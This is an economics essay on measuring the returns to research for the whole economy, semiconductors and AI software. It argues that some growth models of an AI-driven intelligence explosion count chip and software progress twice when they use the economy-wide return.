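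American firms also use ideas from research abroad, which US research spending leaves out. Bloom and colleagues look at two wider counts of researchers. The number in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold from 1981 to 2015, or by about 3.6% a year. With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold from 1994 to 2015, or by about 3.1% a year. They conclude that the fall in research productivity is comparable or larger with wider measures, which means that r is about the same or lower. The choice of measure matters most for recent decades. Using the OECD's 3.6% instead of the 2.4% growth in US effort lowers r since the 1980s from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 0.3 and 0.4, which is close to the long-run figure.

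### Which units is the figure in?

Economists include technology in a production function in either of two ways:

- neutral: Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)
- labour-augmenting: Y = K^α · (B · L)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and 1 − α is labour's share of income. In the first equation, better technology multiplies output directly. In the second, it has the same effect as having more workers. The two equations describe the same economy if A = B^(1−α). If labour's share is 0.6, a 1.5% rise in A is equivalent to a 2.5% rise in B. The r for the same research is then 0.32 in neutral units and 0.53 (0.32/0.6) in labour-augmenting units.

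Official TFP growth is in neutral units. Bloom and colleagues describe adding back intellectual property to build the aggregate series, but they do not mention dividing by labour's share. The 0.32 is therefore a neutral figure, and anyone using it in a model where technology augments only labour should divide it by labour's share.

Many growth models already contain that division in another form. Suppose machines do all the research, while a fixed number of people still earn 60% of income in production. A rise in TFP increases output directly and through extra investment. In the long run, capital grows as fast as output, so g_Y = g_A + 0.4 · g_Y, and output grows at g_A/0.6. If the number of research machines grows with output, each 1% of TFP growth adds 1/0.6 percent to research effort, which adds r/0.6 percent to TFP. Growth accelerates without limit if r/0.6 is above 1.

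With r at 0.32, the result is 0.53, well short of an explosion. A modeller who converts 0.32 to 0.53 before entering it into this formula would divide by labour's share twice and get 0.89, which makes the economy look much closer to the threshold than it is. The opposite mistake, using 0.32 unconverted in a model with labour-augmenting technology, makes the returns 40% too low.

### Are ideas harder to find, or is growth?

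Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage, rather than observing ideas directly. Under this definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

Fort and colleagues measure ideas by patents, and study separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still lead to growth. Their data cover all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. In the totals, they find the same pattern as Bloom and colleagues, with research inputs rising threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% towards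 the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of firms' growth that their patents did not predict declined, especially after 2002.

A rise in patents per dollar can be consistent with a high β. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report that US patent applications per researcher rose by about 1.1% a year from 1968 to 2019. Relative to the number of patents already in force, however, applications per researcher fell by about 1.3% a year, as each new patent became a smaller percentage addition to the stock. The second figure is the relevant one because the law of motion is about percentage growth.

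Even so, the returns look much higher when output is measured by patents rather than TFP. The stock of patents in force grew by 2.4% a year, and research spending divided by researchers' wages grew by 2.45%, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 1. With Bloom and colleagues' method, the same data give an r of about 1.5. But nobody knows how much a 1% larger stock of patents raises productivity, and firms may have become more willing to patent what they find, so these figures can't replace the 0.32 in a model of economic growth.

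The finding that other factors slowed growth matters more for the aggregate return. If those factors caused the entire slowdown in TFP growth since the 1930s, none of it is due to diminishing returns, and r is about 0.38. If they also held growth throughout the period half a percentage point below what ideas alone would have produced, r is (1.65 + 0.5)/4.3, or 0.5. Fort and colleagues do not estimate either number. They also object that Bloom and colleagues' approach can match any data by adjusting β for each period or industry. The uneven rates in the table above support this objection, since the same method gives a β of at most 2 for the years since the 1980s.

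Factors other than ideas can also raise TFP. Growiec and colleagues cite a finding by Baqaee and Farhi (2020) that about half of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 came from market share moving to firms with high profit margins, which made the economy use its resources more efficiently. Excluding this half would halve r for those years. It is therefore unclear whether removing everything other than ideas from TFP would raise or lower the aggregate return.

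Fort and colleagues' estimates are also relevant to λ, because the response of a firm's patents to its own research spending is a firm-level counterpart of λ. A response of 0.48 is far below the assumed 1, and would put r at about 0.28 on the calculation above. The comparison is loose, because the firm-level figure excludes duplication between firms and Fort and colleagues warn that their estimates are not causal.

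### Laboratories as well as researchers

Growiec and colleagues think Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort neglects research equipment, such as computing facilities and telescopes. They estimate that the stock of capital used in US research grew by 3.4% a year from 1968 to 2019, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1%. When they fit an equation with both inputs to data on patent applications, they get an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, which means extra researchers are of limited use without more equipment. After they account for both inputs, research productivity fluctuates around a constant level instead of falling. They conclude that researchers lack equipment, and that ideas have not become harder to find.

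This correction would probably not change the aggregate return much. If we give capital a weight of 30% and researchers 70%, combined research input grew by about 2.5% a year, almost the same rate as spending divided by wages. But the 0.32 comes from a period when firms and governments expanded equipment along with staff, so it probably overstates what more researchers could achieve with the same laboratories.

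### Returns to a firm and returns to the economy

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, study productivity in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 using confidential data on individual firms. They estimate how much a firm's inflation-adjusted sales rise with its accumulated research, after accounting for its labour, capital and materials. This elasticity, the closest firm-level counterpart of r, rose substantially. The marginal return on a dollar of research capital doubled, whether they assumed that 10% or 30% of a firm's research becomes obsolete each year. They also point out that if research productivity within firms had really fallen by 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but inflation-adjusted spending on research has grown.

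But managers care about what research earns, and a firm can earn more from research without the economy gaining more. Ando and colleagues attribute the doubling to firms' knowledge becoming obsolete faster. In their model, a firm invests in research until the marginal return just covers the cost of capital plus the value it expects to lose when rivals overtake it. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research have fallen, so a higher return implies faster obsolescence. One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979, which soon had more than 18 rivals in development and lost its lead after Lotus released a better design in 1983.

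This matters for r because a firm-level elasticity holds rivals' research constant. Suppose that when either of two competing firms does 1% more research, its own sales rise by 0.10% and its rival's fall by 0.06%. A study of individual firms would find an elasticity of 0.10, but when both firms do 1% more research, each gains only 0.04%. If the gain later rises to 0.20% and the loss to 0.17%, the firm-level elasticity doubles, while each firm's gain when both do more research falls to 0.03%. But firms also learn from each other's discoveries, which can make each firm gain more when both do more research than when it alone does.

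Ando and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with an aggregate return of 0.32, or with a higher or lower one. They are evidence against the view that the typical manufacturer's research has become less effective for the firm itself. Manufacturing also makes up less of the total than it used to. Fort and colleagues find that manufacturers' share of US patenting fell from more than half in the 1970s to less than a third in the 2010s.

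## How large are the returns in hardware and software?

The method behind the economy-wide figure of 0.32 also works for a single technology if we can measure how fast the technology improves and how fast research on it grows. For chips, the method gives a return of about 5. For AI software, the estimates centre on 1 but range from about 0.4 to 2, largely because AI companies publish little about their research.

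### Who counts as a chip researcher?

The figure for returns to chip research is the 35% yearly growth in transistor density divided by the 6.8% yearly growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by adding up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers, and adjusting it for pay as they do for the whole economy.

Some of this spending had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. Even at Intel, the share of patents that were for semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore try several other measures of research, using patents to estimate how much of each firm's research is relevant. Dividing 35% by the growth of each measure gives the last column of the table.

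| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and for newer firms in areas such as memory chips | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research at chip firms and the semiconductor share at conglomerates, with the same half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
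| Only the semiconductor share of Intel's research | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

A narrower count of research can raise or lower r. Leaving out projects unrelated to semiconductors makes measured effort grow more slowly, which raises r. Counting only Intel's research makes measured effort grow much faster, which lowers r, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. But Intel could build on other firms' discoveries, so the research behind its chips grew far less than 347-fold, and the estimate of 2.6 is too low for the industry.

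The best count depends on the output we want to explain. Research on processor design may not raise transistor density, but it can raise the computing power that a dollar buys. The broader counts are therefore better for explaining hardware quality, and the narrower ones for explaining density.

Gaps in the early data would also distort r. If the 1971 total missed half of that year's research, effort rose only 9-fold, or by 5.1% a year, and r is nearly 7. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this bias by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

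None of these counts tests whether research effort drives chip progress at all. Bloom and colleagues set output growth to 35% in every year, so a trend unrelated to the number of researchers would fit equally well. The extra researchers were plausibly necessary, since the industry treats each doubling as a target for its research programmes, but the growth rates can't show that they were.

### Why chips have mild diminishing returns

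Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Chips went through more than 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so these increases compound to roughly the 18-fold rise in research effort.

Economy-wide TFP, growing at 1.65% a year, takes 42 years to double. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, keeping up that growth rate after one doubling takes 8.6 times as many researchers (2 to the power of 3.1). Research productivity therefore falls by a large factor over about four decades in both chips and the whole economy, but chips improve roughly three-million-fold in that time while economy-wide TFP only doubles.

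### What counts as a better chip?

Doubling the number of transistors is worth less than doubling TFP, so part of the gap between an r of 5 for transistors and 0.32 for TFP comes from the choice of units. When research effort grows by 6.8% a year, each 10 percentage points of annual growth in the output measure add about 1.5 to r. Measuring transistors per unit of length instead of per unit of area would halve r to about 2.6.

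Industry productivity gives an even lower r of about 1.9, which is Jones and Tonetti's 12.8% annual growth in value-added TFP for computers and electronics divided by the same 6.8%. The comparison is rough, because that industry makes many things besides chips, its data start in 1987, and part of its research takes place at firms outside the chip count. But there is good reason to expect a lower figure than for density. If each new generation of chips takes more machinery and labour to make, the industry's output per unit of input rises less than the number of transistors.

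Bloom and colleagues chose transistor counts as their measure because these are the original form of Moore's law. They mention computing performance per watt and the cost of information technology as alternatives. Models of AI usually need computing power per dollar, so a modeller who uses the figure of 5 assumes that this measure also grew by about 35% a year.

### Software before the AI boom

Erdil and colleagues estimated returns for five kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish, with 255 observations of its efficiency and a daily record of test runs. Doubling the test runs raised the rate of progress by about 31% (λ is 0.39), and doubling efficiency lowered it by about 28% (β is 0.48). The resulting r of 0.82 is not significantly below 1. Chess is also the only case where they could show that effort matters. If testing had no effect, data that fit this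 well would occur about 0.4% of the time. But the causation could partly run the other way, since people may contribute more tests when the project looks promising.

For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject, according to the research catalogue OpenAlex. One growth rate can't determine λ, β and the amount of random variation, so they used Bayesian inference. They began with a wide range of possible values, in which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and narrowed it with the data.

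| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r (median) | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and efficiency here means needing fewer trials. SAT solvers look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true.

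The high figure for SAT solvers has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware doubled every two years. The figure is therefore the output growth of Moore's law, about 35% a year, divided by growth of about 8% in the number of authors.

All four intervals depend on the law of motion being right, and a single growth rate can't test it. The results also depend on the initial assumptions, because with so little data the method tends to attribute slow progress to diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Their median estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 and are about 1.5 for the two fields closest to modern AI.

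### Estimates for frontier AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, applied the same Bayesian method to language models, the systems behind chatbots. With published papers as the input, their central estimate of r is above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. The individual exponents are less believable, because the estimate of λ is also above 1. This would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic.

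Papers are a poor measure of research at AI companies, which train many models and publish little. Ho and Whitfill therefore based a second estimate on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. These quantities grow so fast that logarithms are easier to work with. A quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10.

1. Computing power for research grew at 1.30, or 3.7-fold a year.
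2. Staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
3. Computing power made up about two-thirds of research costs, so combined effort grew at 0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15.
4. Software efficiency, measured by the computation needed to train a model of given quality, improved at 1.10, or threefold a year.
5. The return is therefore 1.10/1.15, or 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill guess that the cost share of computing power lies between 0.59 and 0.75. For shares in this range, r stays between 0.93 and 0.99, so the exact share has little effect on r.

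The most recent estimate is almost the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) assume that staff, computing power for experiments and software efficiency all triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. They describe their calibration as very rough, and the rate of software progress is especially uncertain. The estimates they list for it range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model size and which training stages are included. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. The table shows what each rate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

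| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 6.3-fold | Training | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.

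The choice between these rates can decide whether AI progress appears self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues track capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index raises research productivity by at least 1/(6.5 × r), where 6.5 is how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. With r at 1, the threshold is about 15%. They estimate the effect at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, and conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining. With r at 2.1, the threshold would be about 7% and the conclusion would reverse, provided that gains in later stages of training raise the index as much as gains in pretraining do.

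### What outsiders can't see

The growth of research effort is as uncertain as the growth of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, but that count includes salespeople and lawyers, and nobody outside the companies knows how fast the number of researchers grew. They also found no time series for total research spending, and no data on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI systems that help with research.

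This last gap has become more serious. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use averaged 5% of research spending over that period, and everything else grew at a rate that would triple it in a year, then effort grew at a continuous rate of about 1.5 per year instead of 1.1. If efficiency still tripled each year, r is about 0.7 instead of 1.

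Even with complete spending data, the estimate of r would depend on how we adjust for prices. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, which is reasonable if most of the money goes on people. At an AI company most of it goes on computing power, which gets cheaper while wages rise. If a company doubles its research budget every year and its wages rise by 5% a year, dividing by wages gives effort growth of 0.64. If two-thirds of that budget goes on computing power whose price falls by 30% a year, a price index that covers both inputs gives 0.91. With efficiency growing at 1.10, r is 1.7 using wages alone and 1.2 using the index.

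If we divide research spending by wages, hardware progress that makes computing cheaper doesn't count as more research effort, so whatever it contributes to software raises the measured return. An r for AI software that uses a full price index is therefore not strictly comparable with the 5 for chips or the 0.32 for the economy.

### Researchers or computing power?

AI companies have expanded their staff and their computing power together, so we can learn little from their history about what either would achieve alone. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give quite different returns depending on which input we count.

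| Research input | Growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Staff and computing power, weighted by cost | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Computing power only | 1.30 | 0.85 |

The combined measure is the most sensible of the three, but its r holds only if both inputs grow. If AI systems take over research while the stock of chips stays fixed, only the labour input grows. In a simple model where labour accounts for a third of research effort, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by a third, which puts all their estimates below 1. For the OpenAI figures the result is about 0.32, which matches the economy-wide return only by coincidence.

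The penalty is smaller than this if researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. It is larger if every new idea needs a large experiment. In that case, progress will eventually depend on computing power alone, however many AI researchers there are, and r no longer matters for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this by studying how AI companies respond to changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power. Their finding, according to Ho and Whitfill, was that the two inputs substitute for each other if small experiments are enough, but are strong complements if experiments must be close to the size of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive.

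Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic and argue that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The disagreement is hard to resolve because r is so close to 1 that modest changes to the weight given to computing power move it across that threshold.

### A boom is not a balanced growth path

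All of these ratios assume steady growth. When growth is not steady, the law of motion gives a correction:

g_A/g_R = r − s/(β · g_R)

Here s is the rate at which g_A, the growth rate of the technology, is changing. If progress is slowing, s is negative and the ratio is higher than r, as it was for Stockfish. If progress is speeding up, the ratio is lower than r. For example, if the growth rate of software efficiency rises by half within a year while research effort triples, and β is 1, the ratio is almost 0.4 below r.

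New data suggest that something like this may have happened in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since 2022. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a Recent Acceleration in Pretraining Loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

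The loss also falls when a company trains its models with more computing power, so software efficiency did not necessarily grow seven times as fast. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how much computation OpenAI used for each model. But the break makes a single growth rate for the whole period hard to defend.

Research may also take time to produce results. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the new models combined two years of research with a backlog of unused computing power. If so, the ratio of growth rates was too low before 2026, because OpenAI's researchers were making discoveries that did not yet show up in its models, and has been too high since. An average over the whole period would be more accurate than one over either part.

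Pretraining loss also misses much of recent progress because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Capabilities seem to have sped up earlier than the loss did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures shows no change, possibly because models get few attempts and no outside tools on it. Steady growth is therefore doubtful whether we measure software by pretraining or by what the finished model can do.

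Ho and Whitfill also doubt that any r estimated from past data would apply to a sudden jump in research effort. The law of motion has no limit on how much research can happen at once. Taken literally, it implies that enough AI researchers could make years of progress in minutes, but in practice they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

### Borrowed progress

Researchers in one field use ideas and tools from others. When Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020, its efficiency jumped, but the number of test runs does not include the decades of work on neural networks that made this possible. We can add such borrowing to the law of motion as a term X^μ, where X is the level of outside knowledge and μ (mu) is how strongly it speeds up progress in the field. On a balanced growth path,

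g_A/g_R = r + (μ/β) · (g_X/g_R)

The ratio of growth rates is now higher than r because it counts gains from outside knowledge as if the field's own researchers had produced them. If outside knowledge stopped growing, the return to their research would be only r.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, could lead to better chips. They don't think this weakens their argument that research productivity fell, because borrowed ideas raise measured productivity. But borrowed ideas also inflate the estimate of r for chips calculated from their data. If 10 of the 35 percentage points of annual growth came from outside ideas, the return to the chip industry's own research is 25/6.8, or 3.7.

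For AI software, Ho and Whitfill suspect the opposite error. OpenAI's researchers learn from academics, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including academics would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

Both arguments are right, but they are about different returns. Suppose companies and outside researchers each contribute half of the total research effort behind AI software, and company effort grows at 1.15 while outside effort grows at 0.30. Total effort then grows at the average, about 0.73. If efficiency grows at 1.10, the return to total effort is 1.10/0.73, or about 1.5. If only company effort rises by 1%, total effort rises by 0.5%, so the return to company effort alone is half as large, about 0.76. The usual ratio, efficiency growth divided by company effort growth, is 0.96, which understates the return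 to total effort and overstates the return to company effort alone.

So the relevant r depends on who gains AI researchers. The higher figure applies if AI systems multiply research effort everywhere, but the lower one, which is below the threshold of 1 in this example, applies if they multiply it inside a few companies while universities carry on as before.

AI companies also benefit from the work of whoever produces their data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, trained small language models with every combination of the public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress in logarithmic terms. Part of that comes from research on how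 to select and clean text, which company staff may do themselves. The rest comes from larger collections and from outside suppliers. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. An estimate of r that counts only staff and computing power as inputs attributes all of this progress to them.

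## Where does the double counting arise?

The double counting arises when a growth model has separate equations for software and hardware but uses the aggregate return of 0.32 for everything else. The clearest case is the three-sector model of Davidson and colleagues, which uses returns of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general TFP.

### A model with three technologies

The three technologies are software efficiency (S), hardware quality (H) and general TFP (A). Each follows its own law of motion, with its own researchers and its own r. Software and hardware determine how much work AI systems can do:

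AI work = S × H × C

Here C is the stock of chips, measured by what the economy has spent on them. Doubling S makes the existing chips do twice as much AI work, but doubling H helps only once somebody buys the new chips. For this reason, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, describes hardware quality as investment-specific technical change.

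General TFP multiplies the output of the whole economy directly:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

L is effective labour, which combines the work of people and AI systems. The model has four activities that use it: producing goods and services, and research on each of the three technologies. In each activity, AI performs a fraction f of the tasks, and

effective labour = (human work)^(1−f) × (AI work)^f

If f is 0.3, then 1% more AI work raises effective labour in that activity by 0.3%.

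### The explosion condition

Growth accelerates without limit if

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

The subscripts stand for production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). To see where the terms come from, suppose the amount of AI work rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same, and follow the effects until they return to AI work.

1. Effective effort in software research rises by f_S percent, so software eventually improves by f_S·r_S percent. AI work is proportional to S, so it rises by the same percentage.
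2. Hardware research works the same way and adds f_H·r_H percent.
3. General research raises TFP by f_A·r_A percent. Output rises by this much at first, and by f_A·r_A/(1−α) percent once people have invested part of the extra output in more capital. A larger economy buys proportionally more chips, so AI work rises by the same percentage as output.
4. In production, more AI work raises output by (1−α)·f_Y percent at first. Extra capital again divides this by 1−α, which leaves f_Y percent more output and f_Y percent more chips.

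If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each increase in AI work causes a larger one and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and use a similar rule for progress inside AI companies. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, then add the results.

The table shows the value of each term under Davidson and colleagues' calibration and a labour share (1−α) of 0.6. The last column is for the case where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other three activities.

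| Activity | Term | If AI does all the work | Software 100%, others 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | f_Y | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Software research | f_S × 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | f_H × 5 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| General research | f_A × 0.32/0.6 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 7.53 | 1.33 |

Fully automated software research is exactly at the threshold, so a little automation anywhere else is enough to pass it. Davidson and colleagues simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and find that simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. They also find that this result holds despite bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI can't yet do and that slow the rest, if automation advances fast enough.

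Hardware research has the largest effect on the condition because its return is 5. Automating 20% of it would reach the threshold with no automation elsewhere. Automating about 13% of each of the four activities would also be enough. With no progress in chips or software, AI would need to automate about 65% of both production and general research.

The software return is less certain than it appears in the table. The 2025 slides list 0.825 for Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software, but use a rounded coefficient of 1. The general return is 0.32 in both versions, and the condition correctly divides it by labour's share once.

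### Weights in output and in AI capability

The condition above is a special case of a more general one. In the general form of the model, any technology can affect both output and AI capability. Each has a weight τ (tau), which is the percentage rise in output from a 1% improvement in the technology when capital and effective labour stay the same. Each also has a weight σ (sigma), which is the percentage rise in AI work from the same improvement with a fixed stock of chips. Following the effects of 1% more AI work as before gives

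f_Y + sum over the three technologies of f·r·(σ + τ/(1−α)) > 1

A technology with a positive σ makes AI more capable immediately. One with a positive τ raises output, and the economy then buys more chips. The calibrated version uses the simplest possible weights.

| Technology | Weight in output (τ) | Weight in AI capability (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware quality | 0 | 1 |
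| General TFP | 1 | 0 |

With these weights, H and S can raise output only through AI systems. Any gains from a better chip in a car's engine or a faster program for planning deliveries can therefore appear only in A.

Davidson and colleagues set τ to zero for software and hardware, but they take r_A from the data behind the 0.32, in which both weights are positive. Measured TFP growth includes the productivity growth of chip makers, computer makers and software companies, each multiplied by its Domar weight. A technology's τ is close to the Domar weight of the industry that produces it, after converting the technology's units into the industry's TFP. The same progress in chips is therefore counted twice, in H as computing power for AI and in A as part of the progress attributed to general research.

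### What the overlap does to the model

The effect of the overlap depends on which research AI speeds up. In an example economy with invented figures, research effort grows by 4% a year in every field.

- General technology improves by 1.2% a year and has a τ of 1, so it contributes 1.2 percentage points to TFP growth.
- Hardware quality improves by 20% a year and has a τ of 0.01, so it contributes 0.2 points.
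- Software improves by 4% a year and has a τ of 0.025, so it contributes 0.1 points.

TFP grows by 1.5%, so the aggregate return is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The residual return, which counts only general technology and general research, is 1.2/4 = 0.30. The table shows the long-run rise in TFP from 1% more research. The third column shows the prediction of a model that uses the aggregate return for general research and sets the other two τ weights to zero, as in the calibrated version. The last column keeps the aggregate return but uses the correct weights.

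| Research that rises by 1% | Correct rise in TFP | Aggregate return, τ zero | Aggregate return, τ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 0.300% | 0.375% | 0.375% |
| Software and hardware only | 0.075% | 0 | 0.075% |
| All research | 0.375% | 0.375% | 0.450% |

If AI speeds up all research equally, the calibrated version predicts the right total, because the progress it leaves out of software and hardware equals the progress it adds to general research. If AI speeds up only general research, the prediction is too high, because it credits general researchers with chips they did not design. If AI speeds up only the AI sectors, the prediction is too low, because it leaves out what better chips and software contribute to ordinary products.

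The last column shows that correcting only the weights makes the prediction worse. When software and hardware have positive weights, the model counts their contribution to TFP twice, and its prediction for all research is 20% too high. The general form with positive τ weights therefore also requires the residual return in place of the aggregate one.

This example assumes that chips and software are intermediate inputs, like the chip in the car. Computers that firms buy as equipment cause double counting even when AI speeds up all research equally. If computers make up 2% of GDP and their quality improves by 15% a year, the production effect adds 0.3 percentage points to measured TFP growth. But Y in the model is an amount of ordinary goods, which people can consume or exchange for chips. A better computer does not increase that amount until somebody uses it, and the model already accounts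 for better computers through H. If the 0.3 points stay in r_A, general research appears to produce ordinary goods that were never produced. For these computers, a τ of zero is correct and only r_A has to change.

Software investment can also be double counted. Bloom and colleagues add back intellectual property, so their TFP series includes the use effect of software. The model also counts the gain from using AI software in production, through the term f_Y. Little of the software that firms bought before 2015 was AI, so the two gains mostly come from different programs. Re-estimating the aggregate return with recent data would increase the overlap, because firms now buy AI software too.

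### The assumption that the shares are small

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem in section 5.4 of their paper. They write that r_A should be net of the software and hardware sectors, but that they have no good estimate of the two sectors' shares and assume they are small. If the assumption holds, the aggregate and residual returns are almost the same.

Calculating the residual return requires two shares, because the AI sectors are in both the numerator and the denominator of the aggregate return:

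residual return = (TFP growth − contribution of the AI sectors) ÷ growth of general research

The AI sectors' contribution share determines how much the numerator falls, while their share of research effort and the growth rate of that effort determine the denominator. In the invented economy above, all research grew at the same rate, so only the numerator changed and the return fell from 0.375 to 0.30. Suppose instead that the AI sectors do 10% of all research and that their effort grows by 13% a year, while general research grows by 3%. Total effort still grows by 4%, so the aggregate return stays at 0.375, but the residual return is now 1.2/3 = 0.40, higher than the aggregate.

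Removing the AI sectors can therefore raise or lower the return for general research. A small share of GDP wouldn't justify the assumption either, since an industry's contribution share can be much larger than its share of GDP.

### Models with one technology

A model with a single technology covers the same economy as the 0.32 estimate, so it can use that estimate without double counting. Chips and software are part of A, the researchers who work on them are part of R, and neither appears anywhere else in the model.

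The 2025 slides by Davidson and colleagues start with such a model. It uses a β of 3.4, from the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, and gives capital a weight of 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research. With a fixed number of people and no automation, 1% more capital raises output by 0.4% directly and by about 0.03% (0.1/3.4) through better technology. The total is far less than the 1% needed for an explosion. The slides then add software and hardware as separate technologies but still use a return for A that comes from the whole economy, which creates the overlap. They describe software and hardware as having much lower diminishing returns than "the rest of the economy", but the figure used for the rest of the economy is an average that includes software and hardware.

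*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) doesn't count progress in chips twice, because it treats all technology as a single quantity and applies the aggregate β of 3.1 to it. It assumes that TFP grows by 1.25% a year before AI matters, and that AI then raises research effort about fivefold each year for a decade. Technology improves about 50-fold over that decade, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. An r estimated from past data may not hold for so large a jump in effort.

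A model can also borrow the exponent without borrowing the whole return. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a model of the economy and the climate. AI output raises TFP growth, but the effect weakens as TFP rises, at a rate set by the aggregate β of 3.1. A separate parameter sets the strength of the effect. In one scenario, the modellers choose its value so that TFP rises by 0.265% over the decade to 2030. If they used a different β, they would change this parameter to reach the same target. Any overlap in the β would therefore mainly affect their results for later decades.

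### How other models treat general research

Two other well-known models have separate equations for hardware and software, and neither uses an economy-wide r beside them.

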